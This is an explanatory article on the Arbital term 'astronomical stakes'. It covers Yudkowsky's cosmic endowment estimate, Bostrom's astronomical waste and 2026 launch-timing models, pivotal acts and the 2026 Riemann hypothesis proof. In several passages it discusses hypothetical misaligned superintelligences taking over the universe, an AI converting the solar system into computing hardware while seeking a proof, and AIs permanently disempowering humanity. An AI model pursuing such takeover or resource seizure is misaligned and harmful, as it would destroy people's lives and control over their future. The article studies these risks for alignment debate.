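# "Astronomical stakes": Arbital's term for the cosmic value that depends on AGI

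## What the phrase means and how large the stakes are said to be

"Astronomical stakes" is Arbital's term for the difference in value between a good and a bad use of every star that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The people who used the term believed that artificial general intelligence would determine which use came about. Arbital is a website of explanatory pages where Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of the early theory of AI alignment.

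Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev (2018) recalls that Yudkowsky pitched Arbital to him around the summer of 2014, and that he at first said no. Arbital was meant to be a successor to Wikipedia, with intuitive explanations of mathematics and a better way of holding debates online. Neither part succeeded. According to *What's up with Arbital?*, a status post from the project, the team could not find enough people willing to spend time on good mathematical explanations. The project ended in 2017. By then Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on alignment. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how the team behind the rationality forum LessWrong worked with MIRI to move the public pages there in early 2025.

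On Arbital, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant an AI that can learn new domains as people can, with the sort of generality that separates humans from chimpanzees. Alignment meant the problem of creating AI systems that are a good idea to run.

Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* argues that AGI would determine what happens to the stars, and credits the argument to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Intelligent life from Earth has two stable states in the long run, extinction and superintelligence (a mind better than any human at every cognitive problem). After an extinction, new intelligent life would probably not arise here. A superintelligent civilisation would presumably spread through the universe and last for as long as physics allows. Its goals would probably last too, since an agent has reason to keep its goals from changing. Arbital's stock illustration is Gandhi,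 who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows that more people would then die. The stars would therefore be used for whatever the superintelligence wanted once it was advanced enough to keep its goals fixed. That might be the good its makers had hoped for, or it might be paperclips, the standard example of a goal that nobody would want carried out on such a scale.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* contrasts an AI that achieves about 100% of the possible value with one that achieves about 0%. "Astronomical stakes" refers to the difference between the two. The argument assumes that likely futures fall near one of these two extremes, and people can doubt this premise while accepting the rest of the argument.

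### Where the phrase occurs

Most of Arbital's terms of art have their own page, but "astronomical stakes" apparently does not. The index, *AI alignment*, lists *Cosmic endowment* and *Pivotal act* under *Value achievement dilemma* but has no entry for the stakes. The phrase appears without explanation in the text of other pages. For example, *Value achievement dilemma* describes the aim of alignment research as a clear path to "almost all of the achievable value for the future and its astronomical stakes".

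The other four occurrences are in *Pivotal act*, a page about actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky uses the phrase there as a unit of measurement, separating events with a "non-zero impact on astronomical stakes" from those whose impact is "game-changing" and asking where "the largest lowest-hanging fruit in astronomical stakes" is. Related terms include "astronomical achievement", a synonym for a pivotal act; "astronomically significant event", which may be good or bad; and "astronomical failures", whose priority is the subject of a line in Arbital's *List: value-alignment subjects*. In all of these, "astronomical" means that an event changes what becomes of the stars, not merely that it is important.

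The wording is hard to date precisely. The term "pivotal act" went up on Arbital in 2015, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a later LessWrong post. But the present text includes a passage about how researchers used the word "as of late 2021", so its exact sentences are weak evidence of the 2015 wording. *Value achievement dilemma* also went through several drafts. Its LessWrong revision history has one summary in which success means "successfully turning the stars into a happy civilization", and another about steering "our cosmic endowment into a state of high value". Those drafts clearly contain the idea, whichever revision first used the phrase "astronomical stakes".

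Bostrom also used the phrase outside Arbital, in a 2015 talk titled *Astronomical stakes* at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. The talk was about the opportunity cost of delayed technological development, which is closer to his 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" than to alignment, so the phrase covered at least two different concerns that year. Yudkowsky made his point without the word "astronomical" in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), where he borrowed the bank robber Willie Sutton's supposed reason for robbing banks, that this was where the money was. He wrote that superintelligence deserves the attention "because that's where the utilons are—the value at stake" (a utilon is a notional unit of value). He added that being concerned about superintelligence did not mean expecting it soon.

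### "Value" as a placeholder

The size of a difference in value depends on what "value" means, and Yudkowsky declined to define it on Arbital. He used the word as a metasyntactic variable, the programmer's term for a placeholder name like "foo" that the reader is supposed to replace. It refers to whatever the speaker ultimately wants for the future of intelligent life. *Value achievement dilemma* lists finding out what should replace the placeholder as the "value selection problem", separate from the engineering problem of getting an AI to pursue the answer.

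Leaving "value" undefined lets two people who disagree about ethics agree that an AI turning galaxies into paperclips would be bad, and work together to prevent it. Arbital's index lists several possible definitions but doesn't require any one of them. They include the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things worth having for their own sake, such as life, consciousness and truth, and "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves.

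The stakes are astronomical only if whatever fills the placeholder for value grows roughly in step with the matter and energy available. Suppose a speaker wants only that the people now alive, and their grandchildren, live well on Earth. A hostile AGI would still be a catastrophe for this speaker, but only on the scale of a planet, because distant stars add nothing to what the speaker values. Yudkowsky assumes value that grows with resources, without saying so, when he estimates the stakes by adding up years of good life.

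### The cosmic endowment

Yudkowsky (2017) makes the estimate in a single paragraph of *Cosmic endowment*. He starts with the stars that probes from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. He then imagines surrounding each star with solar panels and using the energy for computation, and estimates how many minds that computation could run. He gives the result in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit from health economics equal to one year lived in full health.

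| Quantity | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|
| Stars within reach | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Computer operations per second, per star | 10⁴² |
| Operations per second for one human-equivalent mind | 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 10² operations |
| Minds running at once, per star | at least 10²⁵ |
| Lifetime of a star | 10⁹ years |
| Total | at least 10⁵⁴ QALYs |

Multiplying stars, minds and years gives 4 × 10²⁰ × 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 4 × 10⁵⁴, which he rounds down. Some of his assumptions are conservative. He allows only a billion years, about a tenth of the lifetime of a star like the Sun, and he assumes that a year of posthuman existence is worth no more than a good human year. He calls the whole estimate "extreme handwaving".

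Yudkowsky makes a slip partway through the calculation. The brain figure multiplies out to 10¹⁶ operations per second, and 10⁴² divided by 10¹⁶ is 10²⁶ minds per star, ten times what he wrote. His statement still holds because he presents 10²⁵ as a minimum. Getting exactly 10²⁵ requires a brain that uses 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he may have carried the result over from an older calculation that used that figure.

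The error doesn't affect whether an argument based on the number works, and correcting it is unlikely to persuade a sceptic. Eight billion people each living a healthy century would total 8 × 10¹¹ QALYs, and the endowment is about 10⁴² times that on one version of the arithmetic and 10⁴³ times on the other.

Much larger differences between estimates have caused no trouble. A similar calculation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in the LessWrong post *How big is the cosmic endowment*, gives a total of at least 10⁵⁸ human lives. At a century each, that is 10⁶⁰ years of life, a million times Yudkowsky's total. Readers of the post argued for an even higher limit. One pointed out that a civilisation willing to wait until the universe gets colder could do up to 10³⁰ times more computing with the same resources.

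The number of stars is also uncertain, though less so. Yudkowsky cites no source for his figure of 4 × 10²⁰. A plausible source is "Eternity in Six Hours", Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's study of how far a civilisation could spread between galaxies. An article on the EA Forum gives Bostrom's range as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, so Yudkowsky's figure is four times the top of that range. The essay *If the stars were given out today* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 20 billion galaxies that anything leaving Earth could still affect. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, that makes 2 × 10²¹ stars. The highest of these counts is two thousand times the lowest, but this difference changes the exponent of the total by only about three.

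### What the estimate assumes

More depends on three things that the multiplication takes as given. The weightiest is that a mind running on a computer can be someone, with a life that counts as much as a life in a body. Arbital's index has this as a thesis, *Some computations are people*, and Bostrom is as brisk about it: his calculation includes digital minds "as we should". He also shows what happens without them. Let one star in ten have a planet fit for humans, now or after engineering, and let each such planet hold a billion people for a billion years. With lives of a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives per planet. Over 10²⁰ stars it comes to 10³⁵ lives, the figure in the EA Forum article for biological humans. Leaving out digital minds thus cuts the total from 10⁵⁸ to 10³⁵, a factor of 10²³, beside which every quarrel over star counts is small. (Large artificial habitats in space would win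 back some of the loss.)

The total is still enormous without computed minds, so someone who thinks no computer could ever be conscious has a reason to reject Yudkowsky's figure, but not yet a reason to deny that the stakes are astronomical. If computed minds do count, they can also suffer. One Arbital page asks whether a machine intelligence might contain vast numbers of unhappy conscious subprocesses, and another discusses outcomes worse than death. In that case, a bad use of the stars may have a value far below zero, and the stakes are larger than a total of good years can express.

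A commenter under *How big is the cosmic endowment* questions Bostrom's use of human lives as the unit. His sum counts human-like creatures, each with one identity and a limited lifespan. But his later work with Carl Shulman describes digital minds that might be copyable, close to immortal and capable of much stronger feelings than ours. A future society might even resemble a swarm, in which the individual is not what matters. The commenter writes that counting such beings in human lives "gives a quantitative vibe to something we know very little about". This objection seems right about the exponent in Bostrom's estimate. The commenter accepts the qualitative point that the future could be huge and calls for care.

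The estimate also assumes that probes can cross the gaps between galaxies and build copies of themselves on arrival. They have to travel fast, because the slower they go, the more stars move out of range before they arrive. Bostrom's passage supposes half the speed of light. Nobody has built anything remotely like this, but the estimate would still be huge if nobody ever did. Yudkowsky's arithmetic yields 10⁴⁵ QALYs for the Milky Way alone, with its hundred billion or so stars, and 10³⁴ for the Sun alone. The assumption that minds can run on computers adds more to the full estimate than the distant galaxies do.

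The last assumption, which Bostrom states explicitly as a condition of his figure, is that the observable universe is empty of other civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson's theory of "grabby aliens" suggests otherwise. In that theory, fast-expanding civilisations meet one another long before they reach the limits set by cosmic expansion, so humanity's share could be a small fraction of what is physically within reach. One reader of *How big is the cosmic endowment* replied, "Sure, divide by 1000 or something". As arithmetic, that answer is sufficient, because 10⁵¹ supports the argument as well as 10⁵⁴ does.

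Yudkowsky's estimate adds up resources and assigns them a value. The stakes are a difference between outcomes, so his estimate equals them only if nobody else would use the stars well when we don't. If another civilisation would have settled a galaxy and used it well, the loss from humanity's failure to get there is smaller than the galaxy's full value. If a paperclip-maximising AI from Earth would overrun places where others would have lived, the damage is greater than what humanity itself stood to lose.

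## How it differs from Bostrom's "astronomical waste"

"Astronomical waste" is the older phrase, and writers often use it for both ideas. Bostrom coined it for the value lost by reaching the stars late, since they burn unused in the meantime. "Astronomical stakes" refers to whether a civilisation from Earth reaches them at all, and what its goals are if it does.

### The argument of the 2003 paper

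In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star, the same number as in Yudkowsky's estimate, so this paper is a plausible source for it. The supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

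Bostrom repeats the calculation for readers who doubt that a mind could run on a computer, this time assuming 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star. The loss is then still over 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives per second. He limits the calculation to the supercluster because another civilisation is more likely to reach part of a larger region first.

The argument also assumes that these lives would be good. Bostrom considers this a weak assumption because most people think present lives are typically worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably do at least as well. He also assumes that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other people are happy, and that a good life does not count for less because it comes later. Neither assumption has to hold strictly. The argument still works if only a significant part of what matters adds up in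 this way, even if the future is discounted a little. Someone who cares about friendship, noble character or art can therefore accept it without being a utilitarian.

So far this looks like a case for hurrying. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add some 10²⁹ lives, and no ordinary charity can compete with that. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, because humanity might never settle the supercluster at all. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of colonisation by years or decades at most. A one-percentage-point cut in existential risk is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years. (One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.)

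Bostrom exaggerates a little when he adds that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of colonisation outweighs any effect on its date. By his own estimate, a year's delay loses about as much expected value as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. A precaution that took a year and reduced the risk by less than that would lose more value than it saved.

### Why delay costs so little

A loss of 10²⁹ lives per second is a tiny share of the total. In *Astronomical waste* (2013), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put a rough upper limit on that share. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so before looking at any evidence, one would not expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its attainable value per year. The stars do seem to be burning down, and the galaxies receding, slowly enough to fit this estimate.

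The EA Forum wiki entry *Astronomical waste* compares the loss from delay with the loss from existential risk. A decade of delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe in the same decade has an expected loss (the value lost multiplied by the probability of losing it) of a thousandth, which is a million times greater. Christiano's estimate is crude, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a million for the two losses to be equal.

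Safety matters more than speed because the stars will last so long, and the number of stars doesn't affect the comparison. A thousand times as many stars would make the losses from delay and from catastrophe both a thousand times larger, and safety would still matter more in a universe with only one galaxy. The number of stars does matter when someone compares either loss with something else, such as the good a charity could do this year.

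Putting safety first can mean going faster, because the pace of technology also affects the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth shortens that period and can improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the danger in the near term. Someone who accepts everything in the 2003 paper could therefore still favour speed.

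### Two ideas under one name

Bostrom named his paper after the loss caused by delay, but his conclusion was about risk, and later writers often used the name when discussing risk. The EA Forum entry collects examples, including Carl Shulman's 2012 reference to the "expected Astronomical Waste" if an asteroid made humanity extinct and Siebe Rozendal's 2019 statement that extinction would be an "astronomical waste". Extinction would prevent colonisation entirely, which is a different loss from starting it late. LessWrong's wiki entry *Astronomical waste* defines the term as the opportunities lost "by not colonizing the universe", which fits either meaning.

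The EA Forum entry suggests keeping "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay and using "astronomical stakes" for the cost of failed or flawed expansion. It doesn't cite Arbital. According to its revision history, it first cited a 2016 talk by Robert Wiblin, and editors later added Bostrom's 2015 talk. The distinction is useful, but it was a proposal by wiki editors, not settled usage.

"Flawed" expansion includes futures with large populations. In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (2014), Nick Beckstead points out that an existential risk can be any drastic loss of humanity's potential, whatever happens to the population. His example, taken from Bostrom, is a scenario in which evolutionary pressures make life much worse for all future generations.

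In 2003 Bostrom described safety as the probability that colonisation would eventually happen, and he did not single out AI among the things that might prevent it. Taken literally, that measure would count an AI that turned the supercluster into paperclips as a success. His definition of existential risk rules this out, because humanity's potential would be gone, but he says little about such cases in the paper. On Arbital, Yudkowsky made them the main worry and treated the arrival of AGI as the deciding event. A misaligned AGI might colonise the stars sooner than people had hoped and still destroy humanity's potential.

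Yudkowsky's other change was to replace Bostrom's count of lives with the placeholder "value". This changes less than it may seem to, because Bostrom had already allowed for richer ideas of welfare than pleasure or satisfied desires. Yudkowsky's wording also suits people who don't think the good of the future is a sum of welfare.

### If only existing people count

Safety's million-to-one advantage comes from people who will exist only if things go well. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist now or will exist regardless, so failing to create those future people is no loss. Few future people would have a complaint about how we treated them either, because a different choice would usually have produced different people. As Bostrom notes in the 2003 paper, any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg.

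Bostrom considers two cases. In the first, nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the resources of the stars. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He puts this loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. On this assumption, reducing existential risk is very important, but it doesn't automatically come before everything else.

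In the second case, some people now alive benefit because medicine halts ageing or technology advances very quickly. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give this a probability below about 1%. Whether the benefit to them is astronomical depends on how much extra resources can improve one person's life. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people of modest means, but future technology might turn resources into vastly longer lives and greater mental powers. If it could, even a 1% chance of benefiting would be very valuable. Speed matters in its own right here because people have to survive long enough to benefit, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

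Bostrom returned to this topic 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on the interests of people now alive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

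Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The model assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the medical assumption, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

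The next model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. The annual death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and declines at a continuous rate *r*. Expected remaining years of life, if launch comes after *t* years, are:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

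The first term is the life people can expect during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance of a successful launch and by the 1,400 years that follow. The table shows the wait that maximizes the total.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
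| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, a slip that a reader spotted. His formula gives the higher figure.)

Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon lowers the risk enough and slow progress lowers it too little to justify years of waiting. The formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), however high it was at the start. That means launching at a 19% chance of killing everyone if the risk falls by 10% a year, and at 69% if it falls by 1% a year.

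At an initial risk of 20%, removing one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of about six months in the new model, compared with over 10 million years in the 2003 one. The difference comes almost entirely from which people each model counts. The distant future people in the 2003 model could wait, because the stars would still be there, but people now alive die at a rate of about one in 40 a year.

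Bostrom then adds complications, most of which shift the dates modestly. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3% raises this to 11.3. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years, and a typical degree of risk aversion then raises it to 8.4. Giving priority to the worst-off tends to favour an earlier date, since the old and the sick have less time to wait.

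In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the actual system to study. In one scenario, where AGI would normally be five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says it is not a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects.

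### Replies to the 2026 paper

Most of the criticism was about the premises. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that counting healthy years leaves out other things existing people want, such as happy lives for their children or the survival of the world. Bostrom had considered love of family and thought it roughly balanced out, since the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out that the calculation covers only people now alive, so it leaves out his own concern for future generations. He also objected that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suggested that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

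Bostrom answered on LessWrong that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct. He wanted to find out what it implies, because it might be one part of a more plausible view. That is a fair reason to write the paper, and its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, gives some warning of the restriction, which Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause". But Bostrom states the surgery analogy without it, and a reader who remembers only the analogy will conclude more than the models support.

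Other readers questioned the inputs. One called the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrary and thought that a million or a billion years would favor immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but his formula doesn't support the claim about immediate launch. With a 50% initial risk falling by 10% a year, a billion-year lifespan shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A more important problem is that the main models leave out other ways of saving the living. Bostrom finds that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer delay. He also treats death as the worst outcome, but several commenters thought that permanent servitude or torture under a powerful AI, or under the people controlling it, would be worse.

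One reader replied by rerunning the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% initial risk falling by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. The launch was delayed by at least four more years in every case in Bostrom's table. The reader called the method crude, but the result makes sense because life expectancy changes little near the launch date that maximizes it, so even a small concern for future generations can justify a long delay.

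## How the stakes were used to rank alignment work

People who put safety before speed still have to choose what to work on. Yudkowsky's answer on Arbital was that AI alignment should come first, ahead of other dangers and ahead of most other research on AI. The argument in Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* runs roughly as follows:

1. In the long run, intelligent life from Earth either goes extinct or becomes superintelligent.
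2. A superintelligent civilisation would probably spread through the reachable universe and keep whatever goals it had by then.
3. Those goals would therefore settle what becomes of the stars.
4. Careless developers could build a superintelligence whose goals are worthless to us.
5. Solving the alignment problem would open a clear path to a good use of the stars.
6. People should therefore work on alignment, unless they have an alternative that is easier or safer and opens such a path too.

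The first step leaves out the possibility that a civilisation survives indefinitely without building superintelligence. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, finds this so implausible that, if it happened, he would attribute it to a permanent dictatorship that had banned the technology. But even a bad outcome like that would be a third end state.

In the last step, Yudkowsky accepts that engineered viruses or a war fought with nanotechnology could also wipe out humanity, and that people with greatly enhanced intelligence might find a solution. He then applies what he calls a double test to any alternative. He asks whether it is really easier or safer than the easiest useful form of alignment, and whether success would change the overall situation. An AI that can only report whether a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory would be unusually safe, but it fails the second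 half of the test because nobody knows of any theorems whose proofs would save the world.

The ranking of projects that all affect the long-run future depends on how much each one changes the chance of a good outcome. As in the comparison of safety with speed, the size of the stakes cannot determine their order.

### Why a non-zero effect is not enough

With 10⁵⁴ QALYs at stake, even one chance in 10³⁰ of saving them is worth 10²⁴ QALYs, far more than a healthy century for everyone alive. People could claim that much for almost any project. Arbital's *Pivotal act* includes a rule meant to block such claims. Under this rule, arguing that a project has some effect on the stakes isn't enough to qualify it, and researchers should look for the largest effects they can realistically achieve.

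Yudkowsky's example is a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant proposes a paper on truck drivers losing their jobs to self-driving vehicles, a topic they know they can finish a paper on. When asked what this has to do with extinction, the applicant answers that unemployment could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile, which could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if each link is true, truckers' jobs are one of many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on relations between countries, so little of the effect is left at the end. Yudkowsky calls this a bait and switch because the danger of extinction attracts money that then pays for something else.

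He contrasts it with an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar week, each would have about 190 years to work on alignment. The simulated researchers might still fail, but they wouldn't exist without the AI, so other inputs don't dilute its effect.

The page also compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. Voice assistants and chess programs are ordinary cards, and drawing them leaves the aces in the deck. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Yudkowsky calls a card that raised it from 50% to 51% "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

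That last example shows how rough the category is. One percentage point of the endowment is at least 10⁵² QALYs, and in Bostrom's 2003 paper it was worth a delay of over 10 million years. Eighty cards that each added one percentage point would together add as much as the one that moves the share from 10% to 90%. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody would need the category if they could put solid numbers on each project's effect. The category helps guard against wishful arguments, but it is a poor guide to the value of modest, real improvements.

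He also classes a card that slows the dealing by 1% as insignificant. This follows only if the deck stays the same in the meantime. If researchers use the extra time to make progress on alignment, slower dealing also means more red aces. When a LessWrong commenter suggested that destroying every chip factory would buy a decade, Yudkowsky replied that people would rebuild them within a generation and face the same problem. He said the effect would have to last to count, as it would if nanomachines melted every large cluster of AI chips and stopped anyone from building more. He chose that example because it was unrealistic, and he admitted that he didn't know how any laboratory or government would come to carry out a pivotal act.

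Arbital's *List: value-alignment subjects* extends the complaint to a whole field. According to one entry, "ethics" work on AI doesn't prioritize astronomical failures over "survivable small hits", yet has more prestige and is easier to publish and to understand. The list is an outline and offers no evidence for this. Its reason for the ranking doesn't depend on how many stars are at stake, because it describes astronomical failures as those that are immediately catastrophic or destroy the ability to recover from errors. A society can retrain truck drivers, or mourn the victims of malfunctioning robotic cars and fix the software, but it can't recover from extinction.

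One objection is that the hardest problems may be too hard, in which case a modest paper is better than nothing. Yudkowsky answers that this justifies the trucking paper only if no other neglected and workable project would do more. That is reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend on how tractable alignment is, which cannot be inferred from the size of the stakes.

### The change of definition in 2021

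Until November 2021, Arbital used "pivotal" for both disasters, such as an AI taking over the universe, and successes, such as uploading human researchers. This caused confusion when people asked how hard a pivotal act would be, because destroying the world seems much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, a colleague rewrote the page to define a pivotal act as always good, call its opposite an existential catastrophe, and use "astronomically significant event" for both.

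The opening definition also became narrower. It used to include any event that changed the conditions under which humanity would later win or lose, but now it includes only events that settle a win or drastically raise its probability.

### A test case: the Riemann hypothesis

*Pivotal act* lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis among the events without astronomical significance. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several independent checking programs confirmed the proof within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains.

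Yudkowsky was alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him calling the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky compared the result to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but made by a process that may reach it. He wrote that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

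This is compatible with the old classification, because a sign of danger need not be a cause of it. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians already assumed, has no bearing on who controls the stars. An AI able to prove it may affect that a great deal, but the list didn't discuss this. The distinction between the theorem and what an AI does to prove it is old. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly due to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked for a proof turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone.

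People disagree about how much the proof shows. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, allows that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, thinks we are lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act freely in the wider world, because such an AI might now do alignment research, much like Yudkowsky's fifty fast researchers. A commenter replied that this plan works only if robust alignment is possible, and that if achieving it is much harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, the same AI will help people build more powerful systems first.

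The commenter's worry is somewhat reasonable because Lean can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while nobody has a comparable program for checking that a superintelligence is safe. An AI solving alignment would be a pivotal act, but the proof only makes it easier to believe that an AI could do this.

### The case against single decisive events

Some readers rejected the idea of pivotal acts altogether. One LessWrong commenter argued that people seldom make a complex system safe by a single heroic intervention. The commenter's example was a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by improving many parts and adding layers of defence so that one failure doesn't spread. A commando raid on the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but nobody would plan for safety that way. The commenter expected much of the pressure towards alignment to come from ordinary incentives,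 such as the better performance of aligned systems, and challenged readers to name any pivotal acts in the past three billion years.

A defender of the concept answered that AGI is new, so the absence of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence. The defender added that people can't use a general rule about complex systems to recognise its exceptions, and that those who rely on it too heavily will die if AGI is one. The defender saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate action. The critic replied that a smooth path could still take deliberate effort, spread over many steps that nobody would recognise as decisive at the time.

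Both sides think somebody has to act, but they disagree about whether small improvements add up. Arbital's definition can't settle this, because although it is right that one input to world economic growth makes little difference among thousands of others, eighty separate one-point improvements in the odds would matter. Another participant suggested a more useful question for people who dislike the term, which is whether a set of plans, taken together, would end the period in which AI could destroy the world. Layered defences might do that without including a pivotal act.

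### Between all and nothing

Contrasting an AI that achieves nearly 100% of possible value with one that achieves nearly 0% leaves out futures in which humanity survives with very little. If AIs took the rest of the universe and left us the Sun, we would have one star out of 4 × 10²⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of the endowment. If value is proportional to resources, this future is practically as bad as extinction. Yet on Yudkowsky's figures, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds at a time, about a million billion times the present population.

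*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, argues that something like this is a likely result of the current course. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, and so no reason to exploit them the way people exploit farm animals. Keeping them in comfort would take only a little matter and computing power, so even a slight concern for human welfare would be enough to make it do this. Training on human writing might supply that concern. Similarly, people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took little effort and posed no risk. Humans would still lose nearly all the resources they might have had, and with them the chance to grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge.

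Commenters thought this outcome precarious, because AIs with slightly less concern for humanity would let it die and AIs with slightly more would share power. One compared the sunlight Earth needs to a couple of dollars that a billionaire would never miss but still doesn't give to strangers. Another answered that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough. The post's author admitted that a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Survival and later recreation both amount to about 0% of the endowment, but they are very different for people alive today.

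Soares's own scale has more steps, with seven grades of futures. He gave rough odds for a world in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere. The table converts his odds into percentages.

| Grade | What it means | Chance without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human-level civilisations | 68% |
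| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | About 0% |

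These odds put most of the probability on futures that almost anyone would call wonderful. But Soares guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude worse" than using a fully aligned superintelligence. Two orders of magnitude would leave 1% of the possible value, so even a Weak Utopia could achieve close to 0% of it. Ten trillion trillion happy people around the Sun, with nothing of value anywhere else, would be no better than "Meh". He expects a misaligned AI to leave a wasteland, so he largely agrees with Yudkowsky about the two results of building AGI, and the middle of his scale matters mainly if neither happens.

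### Maxipok and Dichotomy

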